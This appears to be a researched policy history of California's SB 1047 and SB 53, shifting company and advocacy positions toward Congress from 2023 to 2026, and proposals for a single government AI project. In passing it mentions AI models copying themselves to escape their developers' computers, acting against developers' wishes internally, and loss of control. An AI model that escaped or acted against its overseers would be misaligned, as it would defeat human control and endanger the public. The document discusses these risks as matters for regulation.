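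OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that biological and nuclear risks were national security matters for federal agencies, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That is nearly right, because Kwon objected mainly to regulation by a state. Sam Altman had asked Congress for licensing in May 2023, which would have been stricter than SB 1047. It is consistent to want federal rules and oppose state ones, but Congress had passed none, so OpenAI was opposing the only binding rules it was likely to face soon.

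Meta complained that the bill would require compliance with "standards that don't exist" and impose unrealistic duties on open-source providers, the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported. Lofgren also thought the science was too immature. She objected that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. AI ethics researchers had raised a similar objection to the pause letter.

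The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would soon apply to start-ups, because the computation used in training was growing about fourfold a year. It compared the bill's computation threshold to the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. The comparison is weak because a model also had to cost over $100 million to train, so cheaper models would have stayed exempt however powerful computers became. The firm also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and these models were trained from scratch. It correctly noted that the bill then set no minimum cost for fine-tuning.

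Open-source developers had a stronger objection. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. SB 1047 would have made the original developer responsible for altered copies of its model unless the alterations were very large. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* pointed out that Meta could not stop strangers from removing a model's safeguards, so it might be able to comply only by keeping the weights private. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, told the same outlet that if the bill stopped such releases, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped".

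The Assembly committee, which supported the bill, noticed the same problem. According to OpenAI, 50 to 100 examples are enough to begin changing a model's behaviour. The committee put this at about 200,000 tokens, while leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion, or 65 million times as many. Yet the original developer would remain responsible for its model until someone had retrained it using computation equal to nearly a third of the threshold. The committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

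### What the critics won

The bill that passed the Senate in May also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. As algorithms improved, this clause would have applied to smaller and cheaper models. Wiener dropped it in June and added the $100 million minimum. Most of the other concessions came on 15 August. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists them.

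| Provision | Before August | As passed | Who had objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, overseen by a new board | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Fines | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic |
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" | Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face |
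| False certification | Perjury | No new criminal liability | Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic |
| Fine-tuning | No minimum cost | At least $10 million | Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic |
| Prices for computing and models | Uniform public price lists | No rule | Anthropic |

Advocates also gained from the amendments, which required developers to publish their safety plans instead of only filing them with the state, made the agency's rules for auditors binding, and narrowed the exemption for public information. If a model combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon, its developer could no longer claim the exemption on the grounds that each paper was already public.

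On 19 August, in another letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren and several other members of Congress acknowledged that the concessions had improved the bill. They still saw "substantial problems" with its basic design.

### Anthropic's qualified approval

In July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it did not support the bill, but would if legislators made all the changes it proposed. It agreed that AI might soon make catastrophes possible and that companies had too little reason to prevent them. But it thought the state was likely to get the details wrong. Anthropic's own leaders had spent months on a safety policy and still found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product.

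Anthropic therefore proposed relying on deterrence. Each large developer would publish a safety plan of its own design, and the state would punish it for lying about the plan or failing to carry it out. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a terrorist was the immediate cause. Anthropic argued that AI developers differ from laptop makers, whom nobody would hold liable for a terrorist's plot, because AI developers can train a model to refuse.

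Anthropic hoped this would appeal to people who doubted the danger, since they could ignore it "at their own peril", but much of the harm would fall on other people. No company can pay for damage that exceeds its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest catastrophes, such as an event that kills millions, and stronger for a cyberattack that costs $500 million.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It considered the bill about halfway between the original and the version it wanted. The audits, the 72-hour deadline and the checks on cloud customers remained, and the Attorney General could still ask a court to intervene before any harm occurred. Anthropic thought these burdens would be manageable if the state used its powers with restraint.

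Anthropic changed its position on SB 1047 because legislators had addressed many of the objections it had specified in advance, though it still did not endorse the bill. The company had a commercial interest in lighter rules, but it accepted a duty of care that its larger rivals were resisting. It preferred federal law in theory but expected Congress to act too late.

### The veto

Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that SB 1047 selected which models to regulate by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and for imposing strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

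Wiener replied that the governor thought the bill both went too far and did not go far enough. Newsom's objections do point to different laws. If small models are dangerous, the state should regulate more models, but if the danger depends on where a model is used, it should regulate the hospital or power company that uses it. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that restrictions on use would be unenforceable once a dangerous model existed. His argument is persuasive about terrorists, who would ignore such restrictions, but less so about a hospital's diagnostic system.

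Newsom announced that the AI scientist Fei-Fei Li would help lead an expert study of the risks, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Li had publicly opposed the bill.

### Why 10²⁶ operations?

A developer can estimate how much computation a training run will take before it begins, when nobody can yet measure the model's dangers. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations at six operations per parameter for each token. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ with a model of that size. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had used the same 10²⁶ threshold to decide which developers must report to the government, while the EU chose 10²⁵ for its rules. Understanding AI estimated that 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100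 million in 2024, so the threshold applied to companies that could afford safety testing.

Nothing special happens to a model when its training reaches 10²⁶ operations. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) questioned whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of computation, and expected existing thresholds to fail.

One problem with compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less compute. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argued that start-ups, universities and Chinese laboratories have to economise anyway, and that thresholds give large companies a reason to do so too. DeepSeek's R1, which nearly matched OpenAI's best product four months after the veto, supported this argument. Its base model used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion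 tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold.

The $100 million minimum would have made this worse. At the rate of chip improvement that Belrose cited in the pause debate, $100 million would buy four times as much computing after five years. The bill covered only models that exceeded both limits, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would by then have cost too little to be covered. Understanding AI wrote that this might eventually leave the bill "toothless".

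Without a minimum cost, a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶ operations. They found that a law covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a steadier number, about 15 new models a year.

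Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written the month after the veto, defended thresholds as a first filter. Regulators would require tests of every model above the threshold and restrict only those that proved dangerous. They could raise the threshold if a whole generation of models proved harmless. Without one, they would have to test every new model, which would cost start-ups far more than SB 1047 would have. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, cannot be measured until after release. Transformer conceded that computation is a crude proxy, and that models such as OpenAI's o1, which improve by reasoning at length, make it less reliable still. It suggested also counting the computation used in later training or in answering questions.

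This answers much of Newsom's complaint. SB 1047 used size only to decide who had to run tests, and a developer could release a huge model that posed no unreasonable risk. Transformer's argument also partly holds after R1, because it is about where new abilities first appear, and o1 came before R1. But R1 came only about four months later. A threshold that catches the first dangerous model gives society little time to prepare if a model below it can soon do the same. Transformer did not settle how to handle abilities that spread to smaller models.

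### SB 53

In June 2025, Newsom's experts published a report recommending transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, follows this approach. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, the law "codifies" voluntary commitments that companies such as OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic had already made.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
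|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations, including later training |
| Developers | Any developer of a covered model | Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Catastrophe | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Developer chooses the measures, publishes them and must follow them |
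| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | Dropped |
| Audits | Every year | Dropped |
| Cloud customers | Identity checks | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Fines | Up to 10% of training cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |
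| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although that threshold had been Newsom's main stated reason for vetoing SB 1047. It also applies whether or not a model is used in a high-risk setting. But it dropped SB 1047's duty of care and most of the means of enforcing that duty, which suggests that these had mattered more to the governor than the veto message implied.

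Encode, Economic Security California Action and a newer group, the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it before the final vote, and Meta called it a step in the right direction. OpenAI did not endorse the bill before Newsom signed it, and asked him to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead. By then, much of the industry wanted Congress to override state AI laws altogether.

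Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which gave it most of what it had sought in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. But the law did not include the liability that was supposed to make safety plans effective. Anthropic had called such incentives essential in August 2024, because under transparency alone companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. SB 53 fell short of that standard because it penalizes developers for breaking their safety plans but not for having weak ones.

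In 2024 Anthropic wrote that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were clearer. In July 2026 Dario Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests of every sufficiently capable model. This roughly matches the schedule Anthropic had given, so its later demand for stricter rules is not good evidence that its principles changed.

### Changed minds or lower expectations?

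The sponsors' statements suggest that they accepted what could pass. Calvin called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble", and Sunny Gandhi of Encode promised to keep fighting. Neither described liability or audits as a mistake. Wiener said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". SB 53 made some of those commitments enforceable, so he could support it without giving up that view.

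Events in New York support this reading. In June 2025 the state's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Encode supported the bill, and Calvin, who had moved to New York, worked on it while California's legislature was considering SB 53. Advocates who had stopped believing in such a ban would probably not have sought one in another state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

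Encode asked for licensing in October 2023, then moved to a duty of care and, within two years, to transparency. The Center for AI Safety proposed rules in 2023 for models above 10²³ operations, but in 2024 its lobbying arm supported a threshold a thousand times higher. New evidence may explain some of that shift, since Andreessen Horowitz cited a count of more than 40 models above 10²³ operations in 2023, and none had caused a catastrophe.

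### Two lessons from the veto

Anthropic told Newsom that SB 1047 had provoked so much opposition partly because its supporters had "underrated" the burdens unrelated to catastrophic risk and moderated the bill too late. It feared that the public would come to associate safety rules with illogical ones. On this view, SB 53 succeeded because it left out such burdens from the beginning, and New York then had a model to copy.

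By 2026 some campaigners had drawn the opposite lesson, that concessions were useless. They saw SB 1047 as the kind of mild measure that cautious advocates had always recommended, and most of the industry had fought it anyway. They argued that advocates should instead build a mass movement with unions, churches and other campaigns, until a pause became politically plausible. They answered the objection that AI safety people are bad at organising by saying that they could learn from experienced activists, including those in the animal movement.

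SB 53 shows that moderating a bill can help it become law, but it left out most of what SB 1047's supporters had wanted. Whether that counts as success depends on how much good published safety plans do when companies have no duty to make them adequate. The campaigners treat the companies as more united than they were, since Anthropic and Musk both came to favour SB 1047.

The veto is weak evidence for either lesson. Both houses had passed the bill, and a different governor might have signed it. Wiener's office cited polls showing overwhelming support for the bill, but Newsom vetoed it. A mass movement might have changed his decision if its members had been willing to vote on the issue.

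## What companies and safety groups asked of Congress, 2023 to 2026

Companies and safety groups had been asking Congress for a law on frontier AI since 2023, but it passed none while California and New York were writing theirs. Their requests changed several times. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed licensing in May 2023, but two years later told senators that requiring government approval in advance would be disastrous. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted mandatory safety tests in July 2023 and argued for transparency rules in 2025. In June 2026 he again asked for mandatory tests, and also for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

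### Altman in 2023 and 2025

On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee questioned Altman about the dangers of AI. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make as "queen or king for a day". According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted models to pass specific tests before release, such as a check on whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers, and independent experts to audit the results.

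Altman added that he wanted such an agency as the field approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the models of 2023 did not need one. He thought people should treat AGI as seriously as other very powerful technologies.

He returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, asked how harmful it would be to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's. He replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

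Altman's reasons were mostly about speed and foreign competition. He thought American models were ahead of China's, but not by much. He argued that if American rules restricted the data, computing power or products that companies could offer, people would use better products from elsewhere. He said OpenAI already launched some features late in the EU because of the long process there. He also feared that government would set standards too early, and wanted the industry to work them out first. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, needed to set standards for AI, the other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

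He still told another senator that self-regulation was not enough. But he said he had grown more afraid of regulation going too far as he had "learned more about how the world works". He did not explain his change of mind more directly than that.

Altman had said in 2023 that licensing would become necessary as AI got close to AGI, which makes it possible to check whether he was later applying the same principle to new facts. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, his written statement for the 2025 hearing, Altman (2025) said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. By his own forecast the case for licensing had become much stronger, yet in the statement he asked for more infrastructure rather than licensing. He could have answered Cruz by distinguishing a heavy-handed process from a narrow licence for a few very powerful systems, but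 he did not.

China had narrowed the gap since 2023. DeepSeek had released R1 less than four months before the hearing, which gave a real reason to worry about delay. Washington had also lost interest in restraining AI. Fortune (2025) observed that the hearing was all about winning the race to dominate the technology, and Altman had recently stood beside Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion investment in data centres. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi's main guess is that Altman was doing his best to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes". That fits the evidence better than a change in his view of the danger, because he did not say that AGI had turned out to be safer than he thought.

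In June 2026 OpenAI moved partly back to its 2023 position, again supporting tests for models but not a requirement that models pass them. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that the company's new policy blueprint accepted mandatory evaluation of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. But OpenAI did not want CAISI to "approve or block deployments".

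### Amodei's return to mandatory tests

Amodei testified ten weeks after Altman's first appearance. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Existing models could supply some of the difficult steps, though unreliably, and he expected that models might supply all of the steps in two to three years. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) therefore recommended that new models pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" both during development and before release. Congress could make the tests mandatory for every developer. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially, and wrote that a slowdown "may be a necessary outcome".

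He also warned that the science of testing AI was at an early stage, and that developers could not easily discover everything a model might do wrong without releasing it widely. He therefore wanted the government to fund research on measurement, preferably through NIST.

By June 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei was asking Congress for less than he had before. In a guest essay for The New York Times, which CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* dates to 5 June, he urged Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies. Anthropic also supported state transparency laws in California, New York and later Illinois.

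A year later Amodei decided that these measures were no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he gives two reasons for his earlier restraint. The first is that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so an early law might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own safety policy, where he thought requirements that hardly mattered could easily take up 95% of the effort, and a law is much harder to change than a company's policy. The second is that transparency laws, data collection and limits on chip exports "have felt like all that was possible" while most policymakers thought of AI as another consumer technology.

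He writes that the evidence became undeniable in 2026. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's own model, which found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He thinks biological risks might follow soon.

The essay leaves out Amodei's July 2023 testimony, in which he had already recommended mandatory tests that models must pass. His 2026 position is therefore largely a return to his earlier one. The timing also roughly matches his forecast of two to three years, and he already had doubts about testing in 2023. It is unclear how much ignorance and politics each mattered as obstacles. If the obstacle was ignorance, Anthropic thought transparency was the right policy in 2025, but if it was politics, Anthropic wanted more than transparency and kept fairly quiet about it.

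### Anthropic's proposal of June 2026

Anthropic published a detailed framework with the essay. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, but it would still have missed DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic (2026) concedes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that regulators might eventually need a threshold based on capabilities.

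Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework, a report on each major new model and, every six months, an assessment of their overall risk. The assessment would also cover any substantially riskier models that they used only internally. Developers would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the government.

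Within six months of the law taking effect, each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models, and say in a published review whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions. Anthropic worried that companies would shop around for lenient evaluators. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, at least when the stakes were high.

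On the power to block a model, Amodei's essay is firmer than the framework. He wrote that government should block or reverse the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards. The framework sets out "a range of options" and says policymakers could begin with a lighter one. In the version it describes most fully, a government agency could act for four reasons:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
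- The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the independent one found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the developer or forbid it to deploy more models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could make the developer restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, Congress could require the agency to go to court first, with temporary orders available in an emergency. Congress could also forbid the agency to act on its own judgement of the risk.

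That last safeguard would make the evaluator very important. If government scientists believed that a model could help someone make a virus, but the company and a qualified evaluator with good access disagreed, the agency could do nothing. The safeguard would stop a president from inventing a danger to punish a company, but it would also stop a competent agency from correcting a bad evaluation.

The framework also doesn't clearly require an evaluator to finish before a developer releases a model. A developer could apparently deploy a new model first and face the agency later, so this is not licensing as Altman meant it in 2023. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* nevertheless described Anthropic's ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

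### Is AI like aviation?

Amodei compared AI to cars and aeroplanes in 2023, and in 2026 he proposed modelling its regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA certifies a new aircraft design before airlines may carry passengers in it, and can ground the aircraft later if a fault appears. The comparison makes government testing sound ordinary, because people accept strict rules for aeroplanes without thinking that regulators are hostile to flying.

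Altman also used the example of airplanes in 2025, moments after calling prior approval disastrous. He told the senators that people who board a plane want to trust it without testing its safety themselves. But that trust depends partly on the FAA's prior approval of the plane's design.

The comparison between AI and aviation fails in several ways. Engineers know a great deal about why aircraft crash, and can test a wing until it breaks. Amodei himself told Congress in 2023 that testing was much less developed for AI than for aircraft. An AI regulator modeled on the FAA would therefore have to certify models before anyone had a reliable way to tell whether they were safe.

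A model can also be dangerous before its release, unlike an aircraft in its hangar. Thieves might steal it, or it might act against its developer's wishes while working inside the company. The policy analyst Dave Kasten, quoted in Transformer, pointed out that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew about it. Anthropic's framework partly addresses these risks by covering internal models and requiring protection against theft. Grounding also works badly for open-weight models.

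Even aviation has had trouble with independent evaluation. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft and Boeing corrected the design. An AI catastrophe might leave less opportunity to learn from mistakes. Amodei allows for this when he writes that future AI may resemble nuclear materials that people could turn into weapons, and would then need stricter rules than he was proposing.

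### The fight over state laws

Many companies wanted Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters said companies could not cope with fifty different sets of rules. The moratorium included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

In a New York Times essay, Amodei opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" and warning that it would leave the country with "no national policy as a backstop" (quoted in *Anthropic's CEO wrote an op-ed against the proposed 10-year moratorium*). He thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off" (Fortune, 2025).

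On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with a Republican colleague fell through.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so companies that wanted a single national rule still needed Congress.

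In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that offered safety rules in return for preemption. Their Great American AI Act would give CAISI $100 million a year and impose transparency requirements similar to those in California and New York. CAISI would license private auditors, and every frontier developer would have to hire one. The auditors would check whether a company was following its own safety plan, as under an Illinois law passed shortly before, and would also judge whether the plan was good enough. The draft did not require companies to follow the auditors' advice, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would.

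In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate deployment. Safety advocates disagreed about whether the trade was worth it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Alliance for Secure AI opposed the bill. Critics feared that it would block some state laws on child safety and put nothing adequate in their place. Anton Leicht, who had doubted that a mass movement would help AI safety, argued that the bill would begin to build the federal institutions needed for AI, and that waiting for a more sympathetic Congress would lose time.

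Leicht's argument is strong if auditors can compel changes. Under the published wording, states would have given up a real power in return for advice. The dispute may not have mattered much, since House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterm elections and Republican leaders were also sceptical.

Anthropic set stricter conditions for preemption. It wanted states to keep their powers unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Even then, it wanted federal law to replace state law only on the specific matters the federal law covered, and it did not want compliance to protect companies from state lawsuits. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would not have met these conditions, because it gave the government no power to block a model.

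### Money

Both sides spent money on elections as well as lobbying. Leading the Future, the accelerationist network whose donors include OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, part of a rival network that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These are early sums, not totals for the 2026 campaign, but they suggest that the accelerationists were well ahead in funding.

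Both networks planned to spend money supporting the same Republican, Representative Kevin Hern of Oklahoma. Leading the Future's methods also caused embarrassment when its nonprofit arm admitted to running fake Twitter accounts, one of which posed as an anti-AI activist and posted violent rhetoric. The nonprofit called them "parody meme accounts" run by an outside contractor.

OpenAI said it did not direct Leading the Future or know about its operations. Altman said he would love to see money out of politics but defended Brockman's donations as a way to "fight back" against competitors. Transformer noted that Leading the Future existed before the network that Anthropic funds.

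### The coalition letter of September 2026

On 16 September 2026 twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate, which was working on its own AI bill. They cited a series of incidents that summer involving groups of AI agents, and the accounts of several whistleblowers. The letter, published by ARI (2026), makes three demands:

- Government, and not the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
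- Independent evaluators should examine advanced models, and companies should have no choice about it.
- Federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed.

Several of the groups had been asking for AI rules since 2023.

| Signatory | What it had asked for |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | A six-month pause (March 2023), then licensing (October 2023) |
| Encode | Licensing (October 2023), then SB 1047 (2024) |
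| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | SB 1047 (2024); its parent had proposed federal rules for models above 10²³ operations (2023) |
| Economic Security Project Action | SB 1047 (2024), through its California affiliate |

The first demand is stricter than SB 1047, which left developers to write their own safety plans. But it is less strict than the licensing that Encode and the Future of Life Institute wanted in 2023, because the signatories did not ask that companies get permission before releasing a model. They also did not ask for a pause.

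In 2025, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, which lets each developer choose its own safety measures. A year later, they signed a letter saying that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". This is further evidence that they had accepted SB 53 because it could pass.

The letter is poor evidence that anyone had given up a more drastic aim. Its signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, so they could ask only for what they all supported, and they called their demands a minimum. Even Malo Bourgon of MIRI, which wants AI development to stop, signed it.

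The coalition also wanted more than Anthropic did, because it wanted government to write the standards. Under Anthropic's framework, companies would still write their own safety plans, and an evaluator would judge the remaining risk. Both opposed replacing strong state laws with a weak federal one.

### Were the companies writing rules for themselves?

Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules "to lock in its own dominance". That would be regulatory capture, because a large company can afford to comply with rules that may ruin a small competitor.

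Anthropic's proposal counts against the simplest form of the charge. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt, regardless of the size of its models. The duties would fall on Anthropic and its biggest rivals, and fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. A company that wanted comfortable rules would also have sought preemption of state laws and protection from lawsuits, but Anthropic argued against granting either without getting enough in return.

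Other parts would help Anthropic. Anthropic's *Policy* points out that the company already publishes its safety policy and submits models for government testing, so it would have less to change than a rival that did neither. A competitor would face the full set of duties just as it became large enough to threaten Anthropic. The government would also help developers report distillation, which would protect Anthropic's products from cheaper imitations. Anthropic, which investors valued at $900 billion, had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for responsibility is useful to a company in that position.

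Anthropic partly answers the charge in the proposal. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents the size thresholds as a limit on who must comply, and the full framework would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike. Amodei also denies that AI has a marketing problem, and writes that people worry because the risks are real. He agrees that companies can capture governments, citing the East India Company, and doubts that AI can safely be entrusted entirely to companies or to governments. None of this reveals his motives, but if Congress enacted the proposal as written, newcomers would have little to fear from it until they were very large.

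OpenAI's record is harder to explain as regulatory capture. A licence requirement can keep newcomers out of a market, and critics suspected Altman of wanting one for that reason. But he had proposed it only for developers above a certain level of capability, and he opposed prior approval in 2025, when Chinese rivals had nearly caught up and a barrier would have been most valuable. A more ordinary commercial motive fits better. OpenAI offered to accept strict rules when senators seemed ready to impose some, and argued against them once the Senate's leaders no longer wanted any. Under its 2026 blueprint, OpenAI would still decide whether to release a model, even if government tests found it dangerous.

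## Proposals for a single government-led AI project

Most of the laws that advocates asked Congress to pass would leave frontier AI to several competing companies. Some advocates preferred to replace this competition with a single project under government control, the opposite of OpenAI's founding argument for giving AI to everyone. With no close rival, a single project would have less reason to skip safety tests. Security staff would have only one set of weights to protect from theft. If a model began to look dangerous, a government could halt development with one order.

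### An international laboratory

Ian Hogarth, a British investor in AI start-ups, made an early case for such a project in the Financial Times in April 2023. According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he urged companies to cooperate instead of competing, to spend more on alignment research and to accept some government oversight. He also described a more drastic arrangement he called the Island. Researchers trying to build "God-like" AI would work in one highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks, and all other attempts would be illegal. They could sell a system only after proving it safe. An intergovernmental organisation would run the facility, as with CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

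On the link-sharing site Upcarta, one reader thought the essay explained "why we need CERN for AI", while another complained of the "almost child-like geopolitical naivety" of such solutions. The complaint has some force. Governments share CERN's results easily because a new particle gives nobody a military advantage, but a government that expected AI to decide wars would be much less willing to share it. Hogarth soon took a more modest approach when the British government chose him in June 2023 to lead its AI taskforce. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and tested companies' models without trying to replace the companies.

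"CERN for AI" later came to mean a shared European laboratory. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, proposed a research council that would pool Europe's resources as CERN does, according to *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that supports the idea. In its *CERN for AI* proposal, CFG calls trustworthy AI the most critical reason for the laboratory, but it also wants Europe to build its own models and catch up with the United States and China. The laboratory's research might make AI safer, but it would add another competitor, whereas Hogarth's laboratory would have replaced the existing ones.

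### Aschenbrenner's national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on alignment at OpenAI until the company dismissed him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting that the US government would be running a project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. In chapter IV, *The Project*, he calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", but he also defends the project at length as the only sane option.

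He expected the laboratories to merge "voluntarily" rather than be seized by the government. They would work with the cloud companies and with the Defense Department, whose role would be much like the one it has with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He also wanted the Senate to confirm the project's key officials, since Congress had not known about the Manhattan Project.

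Aschenbrenner's first reason was the risk of theft. He thought no private company could withstand Chinese intelligence alone, and that a laboratory's caution would not matter once a less careful government had its model weights. The US government could vet researchers, watch them constantly and guard the data centres. His second reason was that competition might push every company to rush. A single project with a clear lead could "spend some of our lead" on delaying a risky training run, as Nick Bostrom had described in 2016. Aschenbrenner thought ordinary regulation would be too slow when the situation changed every week.

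He also feared that an AI company's chief executive might be able to use superintelligence to overthrow the US government, and would not need employees' help because AI would already be doing most of their work. He had more faith in courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders, which had restrained American governments for centuries. He noted that the special governance structures of AI laboratories had "collapsed the first time they were tested". OpenAI's nonprofit board had dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and taken him back within days.

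Aschenbrenner wanted a close alliance of democracies to build superintelligence. The alliance would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own projects and accepted safety rules.

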